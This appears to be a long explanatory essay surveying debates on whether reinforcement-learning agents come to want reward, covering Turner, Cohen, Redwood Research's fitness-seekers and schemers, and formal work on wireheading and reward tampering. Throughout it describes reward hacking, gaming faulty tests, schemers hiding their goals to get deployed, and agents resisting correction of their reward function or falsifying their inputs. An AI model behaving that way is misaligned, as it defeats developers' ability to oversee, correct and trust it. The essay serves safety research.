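Limited exploration also doesn't help if the robot bumps into the button early in training. Turner agrees that credit assignment would then make the robot more likely to press it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do. He expects a robot that understands the effect to leave the button alone, partly because pressing it would change what the robot cares about. His prediction therefore depends on engineers controlling what the robot can reach until then.

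### Blue walls and early thoughts about reward

A critic might ask why an agent wouldn't think "if putting trash away leads to reward, grab the trash" from the start of training. The first few rewards would then strengthen that thought, and the agent would come to pursue reward. Turner replies that a robot working in a blue room could equally well think "if putting trash away leads to the wall being blue, grab the trash", and training would strengthen that thought too. Nobody expects the robot to come to care about blue walls, and Turner sees no more reason to expect the thought about reward than the one about the wall.

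The reply works well for a network that starts from random weights, which has no concept of blue walls or reward. But the difference between the two thoughts matters as training goes on, because engineers can move the robot to a green room, where it gets rewards without blue walls, but they can't reward it in a situation where reward is absent.

Turner himself raises a related difficulty. If an agent learns many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens its own skills, but all of them could strengthen a thought about reward. In the toy model, suppose the robot learns ten tasks, each with its own thought, and in each task the thought about reward is a fifth as active as the task's own thought. When each task thought has a weight of 3, the thought about reward has a weight of 6, because all ten tasks have strengthened it. The robot now chooses the button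 over the trash about 95 per cent of the time, although the thought about reward was too weak to matter when the robot had only one job.

Varied training helps other general thoughts in the same way. "Do what I was asked" also applies to every task, and it would gain more than the thought about reward if it were more active. Turner replies that varied training favours doing the rewarded activities just as strongly as it favours wanting reward. The toy model can't show which general thought would be more active in a real network.

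Turner tentatively expects generally intelligent agents to value reward weakly, as one motive among others, because they will start thinking about it only after other values have formed. He thinks that some people care about reward for its own sake, and he calls this the strongest remaining evidence that an AI might. He guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. But he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal, so this may not be a choice about reward in the technical sense.

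### Which agents the argument covers

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Model-free methods don't learn or use a model of how the world works. Turner thinks his main lessons also apply to agents that plan with a model, but he expects the design of those agents to substantially affect the values they develop.

Turner accepts the opposite conclusion for some designs, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its world and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward. He agrees that AIXI would kill people and wirehead, unless its reward was something like a constant. AIXI has reward in its decision rule, as Cohen's agent does, but Turner considers AIXI irrelevant in practice because he knows of no real training method that produces agents increasingly like it.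 Cohen and Turner therefore largely agree about what an explicit reward planner would do, but disagree about whether training will produce agents that behave like one.

Limiting the argument to model-free training doesn't settle the question, because a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that plans. Suppose a network chooses between two levers. The good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and the experimenters occasionally swap them in secret. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever if that one was good during training. If the experimenters swap the levers after training has stopped, the network keeps pulling the left one forever.

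A recurrent network, which has a memory, can do better if it receives its past payouts as input and trains through many swaps. It can learn to switch levers after a run of failures, and it keeps doing so after its weights stop changing. Each failure multiplies the odds that a swap has happened by four, so if the chance starts at 1 per cent, a swap is more likely than not after four failures. REINFORCE can train both networks, but only the recurrent one learns to switch levers when the reward moves.

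The example shows that the training algorithm alone doesn't determine whether a policy tracks reward. What the policy can observe and how often its training environment changes also matter. But the recurrent network isn't clearly a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because pulling the good lever is its task and it never has to choose between the task and the reward.

### Language models arrive knowing about reward

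Turner revised his case in December 2025, in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. People had been asking whether language models that cheat on tests had proved him wrong. He thinks the cheating is almost entirely specification gaming, which his 2022 essay was not about. He did withdraw one of his original arguments, but for a different reason.

The argument was that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it started early in reinforcement learning, when the agent wouldn't yet know about reward. People fit this pattern, since they come to value their friends and interests long before they hear of the brain's reward system, but language models don't, because they read about reward during pretraining. Turner says that in 2022 he was picturing a robot with a button and didn't yet understand language models deeply, although the essay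 noted that he hadn't analysed the effect of pretraining.

In the toy model, the thought about reward may then be active from the first update. This also weakens the blue-wall reply, because a language model's training data contains a great deal about AI systems that want reward and very little about ones that want blue walls.

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already has from pretraining. The second is what he calls self-fulfilling misalignment, in which models learn from their training text that smart AIs are always trying to get reward, later come to see themselves as smart AIs, and act accordingly. Third, he thinks that models have turned out to be much easier to steer than he expected, and that a developer who wanted a reward optimizer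 could therefore probably make one. The developer could instruct a model to put reward first, or have it do tasks under that instruction and then train it on the results, perhaps with the instruction removed. This third reason makes a deliberate reward optimizer more likely, but it is not much evidence about whether ordinary training would produce one by accident.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a model's reasoning during training matters as well as its answers. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (August 2025), by Ariana Azarbal, Turner and others, used a similar procedure. The experimenters had a model write answers under one prompt, then trained it on those answers under another. They found that this could make the model more prone to reward hacking even though every outcome in the training data was labelled correctly. In the reasoning in that data, 50 per cent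 of the samples mentioned a test case and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests. If training strengthens whatever reasoning comes before a good answer, a correct answer reached by thinking about the tests would make the model more likely to think about tests.

However, visible reasoning may not explain the whole effect. In a spot check of ten samples, only two looked as suspicious as the examples in the post, and seven looked innocent. A model that thinks about passing tests also isn't necessarily thinking about reward. Turner draws this distinction in another comment, objecting to a comparison between a model that games its tests and a person who wants money. The person wanted money from the start, but the model starts out not wanting reward, and reward merely changes it.

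Despite his three reasons, Turner predicts that reward optimization will not arise spontaneously. By "spontaneously" he means through ordinary reinforcement learning, without anyone telling the model to maximize reward or training it on examples of doing so. Commenters on the December 2025 post disagree about this. One finds it quite plausible that AIs will care about literal reward and will come across ways to get it during training. He suspects many people would wirehead too if they had a reliable way to do it. Another thinks a model would acquire the motive only after encountering a chance to overwrite its reward during training, and that such chances would be very hard to find in a professionally built training system.

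That second reply is a version of the exploration argument, which has become somewhat weaker since 2022. A robot that doesn't know what a button does can find out only by pressing it, but a language model can infer from what it has read that a certain file probably contains its scoring code, and then try editing it. Turner's advice to keep the button away from the agent is still sound, but following it now means blocking every route to the score from a system that can guess where to look.

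He stands by his claims that reward is not by definition the goal and that reward functions don't represent goals, neither of which depends on what a model knows at the start. The mechanism, in which reward strengthens the thoughts behind an action, also still applies, but it no longer supports his prediction as clearly. When an agent could think only about trash, the mechanism led fairly directly to an agent that cares about trash. For a language model, it allows a range of outcomes, depending on how much of the model's successful reasoning was about the task and how much was about the score. The toy model also rewarded both kinds of thought equally. If thinking about the score gets even slightly more reward than thinking about the task, that would also push training towards it.

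## Whether selecting for reward produces agents that want it

Turner's account of training depends on what an agent was thinking about when it received its rewards. A rival argument depends only on which agents survive training. It has three steps.

1. Training keeps policies that score highly, and changes or discards the rest.
2. An agent that pursues reward scores highly in every situation, because it does the task when that pays best and something else when that pays better.
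3. Enough training therefore yields agents that pursue reward.

Turner agrees that training selects for high reward. He denies that the conclusion follows, for two reasons.

### Evolution and red objects

Natural selection favours organisms with high inclusive fitness, which is roughly their success at passing on their genes, including the copies their relatives carry. It has produced people who want food, sex, friends and status, but hardly any of them plan their lives around spreading their genes. Selecting for something therefore doesn't guarantee creatures that want it. Turner concludes only that the selection argument can't by itself establish that training will produce a reward optimizer, not that training can't produce one.

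He also points out that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is always the only red object around. An agent that wants reward and an agent that wants to reach red objects then collect the same rewards, so training favours neither.

Even a slight mismatch between reward and what most agents pursue can let reward-seekers take over, given enough training. In a simple model, 1 per cent of agents pursue reward and 99 per cent pursue red objects, and in each round of training each group grows in proportion to its average reward. If the goal is always red, both groups earn 1 and their shares never change. But if the goal is another colour in 1 per cent of episodes, the agents pursuing red objects earn only 0.99 on average. The reward-seekers are then still less than 3 per cent of the population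 after 100 rounds, but more than 99 per cent after 1,000.

Gradient training adjusts a single network instead of breeding a population, but tendencies inside the network compete in a similar way. A taste for red objects should lose out once engineers vary the colour, while a desire to reach the goal survives because reaching it still earns full reward. Training can separate this desire from a desire for reward only in episodes where the agent can get reward without reaching the goal, or the reverse. For the trash robot, these would be episodes where the button is within reach or the person presses it by mistake. Turner's point about red objects is strong if training contains no such episodes, but the calculation suggests that even a few could matter over a long training run.

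### Evolution is slow, and algorithms can imagine

Cohen thinks evolution is a poor guide to what reinforcement learning will produce. On Hear This Idea, he said that people do fairly well at spreading their genes and are still evolving. If humanity lasts for many more generations, he expects more people to pursue reproductive success deliberately. If that never happens, he thinks it will probably be because people did something irreversible before evolution had enough time to bring it about. He expects future algorithms to drop lower-reward policies much faster than evolution has.

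But faster selection helps separate two kinds of agent only if they earn different amounts of reward. In a world without contraception, people who wanted sex and cared for their children may have left about as many descendants as people who deliberately tried to have descendants. Faster selection would have done little to separate them. Likewise, running the rounds in the example a million times faster changes nothing as long as the goal is always red.

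Cohen addresses this problem with the example of sperm banks, which are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. Evolution can select traits for how they perform in a world with sperm banks only after people have lived in one and had children. An algorithm with a world model can simulate such a world, test policies in it and improve them in advance. Cohen argues that this training can correct a policy that relies on a stand-in for reward, even if the stand-in hardly ever fails in real training.

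Imagined practice could defeat the exploration argument that training can't reward a robot for a press it has never made. But something has to determine how much reward an imagined press would bring. If that is a network trained to predict reward from real trash collection, its data fit both the hypothesis that trash brings reward and the hypothesis that presses do. The network might therefore predict a reward of either 1 or 0 for a press without any trash, and the robot will learn from whichever value it predicts.

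The sperm-bank example avoids this difficulty because it is clear beforehand that offspring are what count. An algorithm that can run the actual scoring code on hypothetical cases avoids it too. Policy-gradient training of language models doesn't work this way, because it scores only answers the model has written.

The analogy with evolution has another weakness. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that current AI systems start by training on a vast amount of human text, so they must learn concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. This makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. Evolution had no comparable way to give early humans the concept of inclusive fitness. But this difference doesn't clearly help either side, since a language model also has the concept of reward before anyone rewards it, as Turner now concedes.

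### New games and superhuman scores

Cohen also points to his example of an agent that plays one new video game after another and has to learn from the score what to do. Training can't have given it a desire to win each particular game, because it hasn't seen these games before. He expects that a neural network good at this would have to do something like hypothesis testing internally.

In his view, even an agent convinced that only the score matters would have a reason to test its score, much as the agent with the paper tested its camera. A more open-minded agent might also wonder whether it could get reward without changing the score.

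This argument shows that a versatile agent has to use information about its goal while it works, but not that training favours an agent that wants to see high numbers. If the only way to raise the score in training is to play well, an agent that reads the score to learn how to win gets as much reward as one that cares about the display. Language models also usually get their tasks in words, so a coding agent told to fix a bug doesn't need test results to learn that this is its job, although it may use them to check whether it has succeeded.

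Cohen's simplest argument is that an agent is unlikely to get far more reward than any person could unless it is trying to get reward. This gives good reason to think such an agent is trying to achieve something, but its goal may be something else that brings reward. For example, a chess program can beat every human player by searching for winning moves. Since it gets reward exactly when it wins, it would get no more reward by aiming at reward instead.

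The argument is stronger when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose a coding agent can honestly solve 95 per cent of its tasks, and the tests for the other 5 per cent would accept a cheat. An honest agent's average reward can't exceed 0.95, while an agent that looks for flaws in the tests can reach 1. With enough training, the agent should learn to look for flaws. But it could do so because it wants reward, because it wants to be deployed, or because it has learned a collection of tricks that work on tests.

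### Different motives, same behaviour in training

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, proposed a way to compare these possibilities, which they call the behavioral selection model. It treats an AI's motives as cognitive patterns, meaning pieces of thinking that drive its choices. It then asks which patterns would act during training in ways that cause training to keep them. To answer this, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph of what the AI's actions can lead to. For a coding agent, a simplified version is a chain:

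$$\text{code} \rightarrow \text{tests pass} \rightarrow \text{reward} \rightarrow \text{influence in deployment} \rightarrow \text{long-term power}$$

A pattern has influence in deployment if it still drives the agent's behaviour once developers put the agent to work. The more influence a pattern gains through its actions, the fitter it is. On this chain, any fit pattern has to produce code that passes the tests, but it could do so to bring about any of the later outcomes, or out of habits that concern only the code and the tests.

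*Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen's January 2026 follow-up from Redwood Research, describes three families of patterns that can be maximally fit. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that leads fairly directly to it, such as reward. Schemers want something that influence would bring them, such as long-term power, and pass the tests to get deployed. Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives that together happen to earn high reward. Such a coding agent might fix bugs when it can, hard-code the expected outputs when a test is faulty, and flatter the user, without ever considering its reward.

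Agents from all three families would behave the same way in training if selection were strong enough to leave only the fittest behaviour. Each would exploit a faulty test whenever doing so increased its reward, so a developer who catches an agent writing expected outputs into its code can't tell from this alone what the agent wants. A reward-seeker would score highly throughout training, but the other agents would score just as highly, so the selection argument is incomplete without a further reason to expect a reward-seeker.

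Selection for reward puts the motive that developers intend at a disadvantage, because an agent that only wants to write good code loses reward whenever a test favours something else. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model to exploit the tests during training and leave out this instruction later. An obedient model then exploits the tests because it was told to, and can score about as well as a reward-seeker. Mallen thinks techniques like this can bring aligned motives close to maximal fitness.

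When several motives are equally fit, training might favour the simplest. A single goal that applies everywhere may be reinforced more often than a narrow habit, as in the earlier toy model, where all ten tasks strengthened the thought about reward. This favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. A schemer also has to remember to stop pursuing fitness when doing so no longer serves its long-term goal. Training never uses this exception, so the reasoning behind it might weaken until only a fitness-seeker is left. Mallen presents this as a possibility and thinks it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

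### What a fitness-seeker might want

Simplicity also doesn't favor reward over the other things a fitness-seeker could want. An agent might want reward on the current episode (a set of actions that share a reward), the return on its current action alone, or influence in deployment, which it would give up reward to get. When a language model gets a single, undiscounted reward at the end of an episode, every action has the same return, so an agent that wants return behaves exactly like one that wants reward on the episode.

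Pursuing the most reward isn't always the strategy that training reinforces most. The PPO algorithm limits how much one update can change an action's probability, usually to around 20 per cent. Suppose that, because of this limit, any return above 2 has the same effect as a return of 2. The agent can choose a certain return of 0.9 or a 10 per cent chance of 10. An agent that seeks the most reward takes the gamble, which is worth 1 on average. But because of the limit, the gamble reinforces the agent's thinking only as much as an average return of 0.2 would. An agent that aimed to make its own way of thinking more influential would take the certain return, and so would one that wanted reward but didn't care much about very high returns.

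An experiment Mallen calls an honest test could reveal the difference between these motives. Developers truthfully offer the AI full control over its weights and training process in an isolated container, and watch whether it sets its own reward to the maximum.

| What the AI wants | What it would probably do in an honest test |
|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | Take the reward, even if the developers later remove this motive |
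| Influence in deployment | Decline, because taking the reward could stop it from being deployed |
| Long-term power | Decline, because exposure could cost it the chance to gain power |
| A mixture of narrower things | Hard to say, since its habits come from more ordinary tasks |

A reward-seeker would take the offer only if it believed it. It might suspect that the developers would interrupt and penalize it as soon as it touched the reward. If developers then trained the AI not to take such offers, it might learn to distrust them, or the training might favour agents that want influence and know how to hide it. Mallen adds that an agent that had pursued reward throughout training might also decline, because it had learned to avoid behaviour that training selects against. A refusal is therefore weak evidence for Turner's view that reward shaped the agent without becoming its goal.

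Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen's sequel, describes current models' misbehaviour as increasingly similar to fitness-seeking but still somewhat incoherent. Incoherence is easier to explain as a kludge than as the steady pursuit of one goal, but an agent with a weak desire for reward among many other motives would also look incoherent.

### Motives that change after training

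Mallen agreed with a critic that the behavioral selection model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives. He says such reflection might turn out to be the main cause of what AIs want. An agent could leave training as a reward-seeker and stop being one after thinking about what it was doing.

In Redwood Research's account of fitness-seekers, Mallen gives two reasons to expect this kind of change. First, "reward" has no clear meaning in many of the situations a powerful agent would face. For instance, it is hard to say what a reward-seeker should want once it completely controls the process that produces its reward. Second, an agent concerned only with its current reward has little reason to preserve that concern. If it also has a weak long-term goal, that goal gives it a reason to influence what it will want later, so the goal may come to outweigh its concern with reward.

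Motives might also spread from one copy of an AI to another. Redwood Research describes how a single copy could take up an ambitious goal during a difficult task and pass it on through shared memory. It cites a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X as an example of an odd trait spreading this way. Mallen compares the process to human culture, which he thinks explains a huge amount of human motivation that selection among our ancestors does not. He expects the same of AIs once they are stable enough to develop something like a culture. If he is right, even knowing every motive that training selects wouldn't be enough to predict what an agent would do with the button years later.

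### Agents that plan

Critics of Turner also argue that the answer depends on the learning algorithm. He limited his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which they think leaves out the agents that matter most. People plan when they make important decisions, and these critics expect any AI capable enough to be dangerous to plan as well. A planner can act on new information without trial and error. If told that the cheese has moved, it goes straight to the new place, while an animal acting on habit has to fail a few times first. A planner that chose actions by their predicted reward could respond just as quickly to learning that a button delivers reward.

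Turner extends his conclusions to many agents that plan, but not to AIXI. He suspects the relevant factor is how much of an agent's computation is search carried out while it chooses what to do. He doesn't expect a system to become a reward optimizer merely because it combines a search through future moves with a neural network that evaluates the resulting positions.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a system of this kind, and some critics cite it as a clear case of optimizing reward. At each step of its simulated games, it picks the move

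$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\,Q(s,a) + u(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average estimated value of the positions the search has reached after move $a$, and $u(s,a)$ is a bonus that encourages exploration. The estimates predict the final reward, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaGo does search for reward, as the critics say, but only through moves on a Go board, none of which changes how the program counts a win. Its success is therefore little evidence about whether a planner that knew about its own scoring code would alter that code.

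Run-time search can also exploit a grader without any change in the policy's goals. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose each answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing nonsense that the reward model scores above every good answer. The chance that the reward model picks nonsense is then about 10 per cent with 100 answers to choose from, and about 63 per cent with 1,000. The language model is the same in each case, so the increase comes entirely from the search.

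Whether an agent that plans would tamper depends largely on how it compares its plans. The trash robot could predict the reward signal each plan would produce, in which case pressing the button would easily score highest, as in the earlier example of 3,600 presses an hour. It could instead rate its plans with a network that has learned from experience which situations are valuable. If all of that experience involved trash going into a bin, the network might rate full bins highly and the button close to zero. Both robots would plan using a model of the world, but only the one that predicts the reward signal would have an immediate reason to tamper.

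In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and whose reward function is wired to a physical button. He argues that the agent's learned ratings will generally come to favour button presses, so it will want someone to press the button, much as a person or animal wants more of an addictive drug after a few doses. He thinks this is consistent with Turner's view, which is only that agents won't necessarily come to want this.

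Byrnes expects planning agents to want noticeable things that have tended to come just before reward, and not primarily the reward signal itself. For the trash robot, both trash landing in the bin and a button press come just before each reward. A robot that watched the button from the start might come to want presses. If it learned about the button only later, it would already want the trash put away when it first considered pressing the button.

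## Whether an agent that foresees the change would refuse it

If a robot already wants trash put away when it first considers pressing the button, Turner expects it to refuse, because pressing would turn it into a robot that no longer put trash away. He thinks the same reasoning holds for most goals an agent might have, and his best guess is that this is why people usually don't wirehead.

The argument assumes that the robot judges the plan by its present values. If it used the values it would have after pressing, it might judge the plan excellent.

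### Ten steps at the button

Suppose the robot has ten steps left. At each step it can either clean, which puts away 1 item and produces 1 unit of reward signal, or tamper, which puts away nothing and produces 5 units.

| Plan | Items put away | Units of signal |
|---|---|---|
| Clean for ten steps | 10 | 10 |
| Tamper for ten steps | 0 | 50 |

An agent that counts reward signal prefers tampering, which scores 50 against 10 for not tampering, while an agent that counts items rejects it because it yields 0 items instead of 10. Both agents predict the same results from each plan, so better prediction would not change either one's choice.

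Many agents might care about both signal and items. If an agent gives signal a weight of $w$ and items a weight of $1-w$, ten steps of cleaning are worth 10 and ten steps of tampering are worth $50w$, so it tampers once $w$ is above 0.2. If the button produced 100 units a step, a weight just above 0.01 would be enough. Turner expects capable agents to value reward weakly, but even a weak interest can lead an agent to tamper when the button produces a very large signal, unless the agent cares less about each extra unit.

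Foresight matters when tampering also changes what the robot wants. Suppose that after one press the robot would want only to keep pressing, and a person offers to put away two items for it if it presses once. A robot that counts items but overlooks the change expects 11 items, two from the person and nine from its own later work, so it presses. A robot that foresees the change expects only the person's two items, so it refuses.

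Tomasik (2014) suggests that whether an agent wireheads depends on whether it evaluates an action before or after taking it. He imagines an agent that could rewrite the code reporting its reward. The agent can give itself the highest possible score if the rewritten code evaluates the change, but the original code would score the change badly because the agent would stop working towards its current goals. Tomasik calls his argument speculative and mentions having heard of actual AIs that wireheaded themselves.

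### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent can send the box a program that alters the next observation. Since the reward is part of the observation, a reward maximizer can have the box report the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

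The agent may be unsure whether it has such a box. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to having one, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Per step, trying to use the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

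An agent that gets a reward of 0.7 per step without tampering needs to be about 77 per cent sure that the box exists, and one that gets 0.95 needs to be about 95 per cent sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident. They present their conclusion as an argument rather than a rigorous proof.

They argue that two other agents would also use the box. One wants to observe that it has reached a goal, so it gives itself observations that show this. The other wants to predict its observations correctly, so it makes them predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge doesn't use the box consistently, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself.

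Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied with an agent that uses its observations to build a model of the world, then computes utility from the state of the world in that model rather than from the observations themselves. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. When they are out of sight, he judges how happy they are from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film doesn't mislead him about the dogs, because he knows it is make-believe.

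He demonstrates the idea in a toy world of three variables, each true or false, that normally step through a repeating cycle of seven patterns. At each step there is a 1 per cent chance that one variable breaks the pattern. The agent observes two of the variables and earns utility by matching the third, which it has to infer. It can also overwrite its observations with any values. Overwriting them doesn't change the hidden variable, and it makes the agent lose track of the cycle. The cycle has only about a 37 per cent chance of running undisturbed for 100 steps. The agent expects to guess worse with false observations, so it doesn't overwrite the real ones.

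This agent avoids the box because it needs information. Hibbard notes that this reason would disappear in a perfectly predictable world, because an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need to observe the world. He offers two examples but no general proof. His method also requires designers to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model of the world. They might specify that a certain John Smith should be healthy, and the agent would then have to find something in its model that fits the description.

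In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) adds a reason for refusing a drug that is closer to Turner's, which is that it would change his motives and so harm things he cares about now. Foreseeing this requires an accurate model of the world, but he thinks an agent without one would have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

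### Present and future values in one equation

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can change their own values, whereas the delusion box changes only what an agent sees. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will use at the next step. For example, a chess-playing agent could discover a command in its text interface that sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens on the board.

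Write $h_k$ for everything that has happened up to step $k$, and $u_k$ for the utility function in force at that step. An agent deciding at step $t$ could add up either of these:

$$\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)$$

The sum on the left scores each future step with the function that the agent will have by then. Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it maximizes this sum. They prove that issuing the command is optimal for such an agent, because every later step then scores 1, the highest possible score, even if the agent loses every game.

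In the sum on the right, the agent scores every step with its present utility function. It must also predict its own future actions. A realistic agent takes into account that changing its utility function will change its behaviour. It sees that a future self with a guaranteed utility of 1 would have no reason to play well, so it doesn't issue the command. An ignorant agent predicts that it will go on playing as before, so it is indifferent to the command and might or might not issue it. The robot that accepted a bribe of two items overlooked the change in the same way.

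| Agent | Values that judge the future | Foresees how its behaviour will change | Attitude to the command | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Makes no difference | Wants it | Afterwards it may care only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Present | No | Indifferent | It may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Present | Yes | Refuses | It resists correction |

The theorem about realistic agents shows that if an agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later gives itself will also act optimally by its original values, in the situations it actually reaches. But the theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. A real agent would have to learn this, and it might learn what some modifications do only by trying them.

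The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that changes its inputs. The chess agent's original utility function is the reward it receives. Even if it never rewrites this function, it might alter the chess program to give a reward of 1 without a win, which would be a success by its current values.

### An intact reward function and a taped-over camera

In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to separate these two routes. Such a diagram shows an agent's decisions, its rewards and the things in between, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to get. The agent may have no incentive even when such a chain exists.

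For an ordinary reward maximizer, a chain runs from its action to its future reward function and on to its future reward. Current-reward-function optimization breaks that chain. The agent still predicts the future states of the world, but it scores all of them with the reward function it has now. If $S_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function at that step, an agent deciding at step $k$ maximizes

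$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

Changing the later function to give more reward no longer raises the agent's total. But the agent can still have a reason to care about the later function, because it will guide actions that affect future states, which the agent scores with its current function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and the agent can also change the function's settings itself by standing on certain tiles.

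| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, and collects both |
| Uses its current function and foresees how a change would affect its actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores how a change would affect its actions | Makes no effort to avoid the user or change the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds |

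Here the agent that foresees the change keeps the mistake. Turner hopes that a robot that wants the right thing would refuse such a change, but the same refusal would lead a robot that wants the wrong thing to resist correction. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the last two designs depends on whether it is more important that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that the user can change it. They cite analyses suggesting that common learning algorithms may naturally differ in how they treat the change. Some versions of SARSA, which learns the value of the actions the agent will actually take, may take the change into account, while Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting optimally from then on, may ignore it.

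These conclusions also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the reward function, for instance, the agent might rewrite it to look more cooperative.

Optimizing the current reward function doesn't remove the incentive to falsify its inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The reward function is the same before and after, so using the current one to evaluate the plan makes no difference. In another version of the grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera, and a function that counts diamonds in the camera image will count the pictures too. An agent that accepted Cohen's proximal hypothesis would also have no objection to the pictures, because its present values would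 concern the image.

Everitt and colleagues, following Hibbard, propose applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs. An agent that taped up the pictures knows that they aren't diamonds. This works only if the reward function reads the beliefs correctly. One version of the agent's model of the world might store 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possibilities as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might store it as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. The agent may therefore want to preserve its model of the world as well as its reward function.

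An agent that is still learning its goal from reward needs a different safeguard. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that it isn't enough for the agent to treat reward as evidence about the true goal. If such an agent rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, it concludes that its situation must be worth 1. The paper proves that such an agent values every action exactly as a reward maximizer does.

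Everitt and Hutter's solution is to forbid some actions. The agent makes two predictions about the reward that would follow an action, one from its model of the world, including its sensors, and one from its current beliefs about the goal. It may take the action only if the predictions agree. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain chess position is worth 1. If it rigged the sensor, its model of the world would predict a reward of 1 with near certainty, but its beliefs about the goal would still give that reward only a 50 per cent chance, so the rule forbids the rigging. They compare such rigging to deciding to look in a fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

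Under this rule, the agent ranks its actions by its current estimate of what is valuable, and it can still learn from honest rewards. But designers must give it initial beliefs about the goal that match its reward predictions whenever the sensors work properly. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably.

### Before and after the first press

The formal agents choose to change their values, whereas Byrnes considers agents whose values change as they go on learning from reward throughout their lives, as people do. Such an agent has a value function, a learned estimate of how good a plan or situation is, and each new reward adjusts it. When the agent first considers wireheading, it judges the plan with a value function that no reward from wireheading has adjusted yet, so it may decline. Once it has tried wireheading, the value function rates it more highly and the agent wants to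 do it again. Similarly, Byrnes doesn't think anyone can get hooked on a drug just by understanding deeply how it works.

Suppose the robot rates a step of cleaning at 1 and a press at 0. Each press moves its rating of pressing some fraction of the way towards the 5 units it receives. If the fraction is 0.3, the rating after one press is 1.5, and the robot now prefers pressing to cleaning. If the fraction is 0.1, the rating rises to 0.5, 0.95 and then about 1.36, so the preference changes after three presses. The robot would never choose the first press, but a few accidental presses could be enough to make it prefer pressing.

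The answer depends on the initial rating of 0. Cohen's agent, which predicts the reward signal, would rate the first press at 5 as soon as it worked out what the button does.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to an agent that has already come to love the button. The agent could get more reward by cutting into the wall and shorting the wire behind the button, but he thinks it could regard this as a terrible plan, because doing so would destroy the thing it values most and make it stop caring about the button. One critic finds this too delicate to rely on, because an agent that isn't very clever might be content with videos of the button, and one slightly cleverer than intended might start to care about the wire. Byrnes answers that videos would soon lose their appeal, because no reward follows them. He also says an agent that prefers the button to the wire isn't making a mistake about the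 facts, so learning more about the wiring need not change its preference.

An agent that no longer learns has less reason to refuse. Developers often keep a language model's weights fixed while people use it. If the robot's weights were fixed, it would lose one step of cleaning by pressing, and its values would stay the same. It would still decline if it counted only items, but if it also cared a little about signal, pressing would no longer mean giving up its future cleaning.

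### Guarding against its own later choices

If a few accidental presses would change the robot for good, it has a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose that at each of its ten steps there is a 5 per cent chance that it hits the button by mistake, and that one press ends its cleaning forever. It then expects to put away

$$0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{10} \approx 7.6$$

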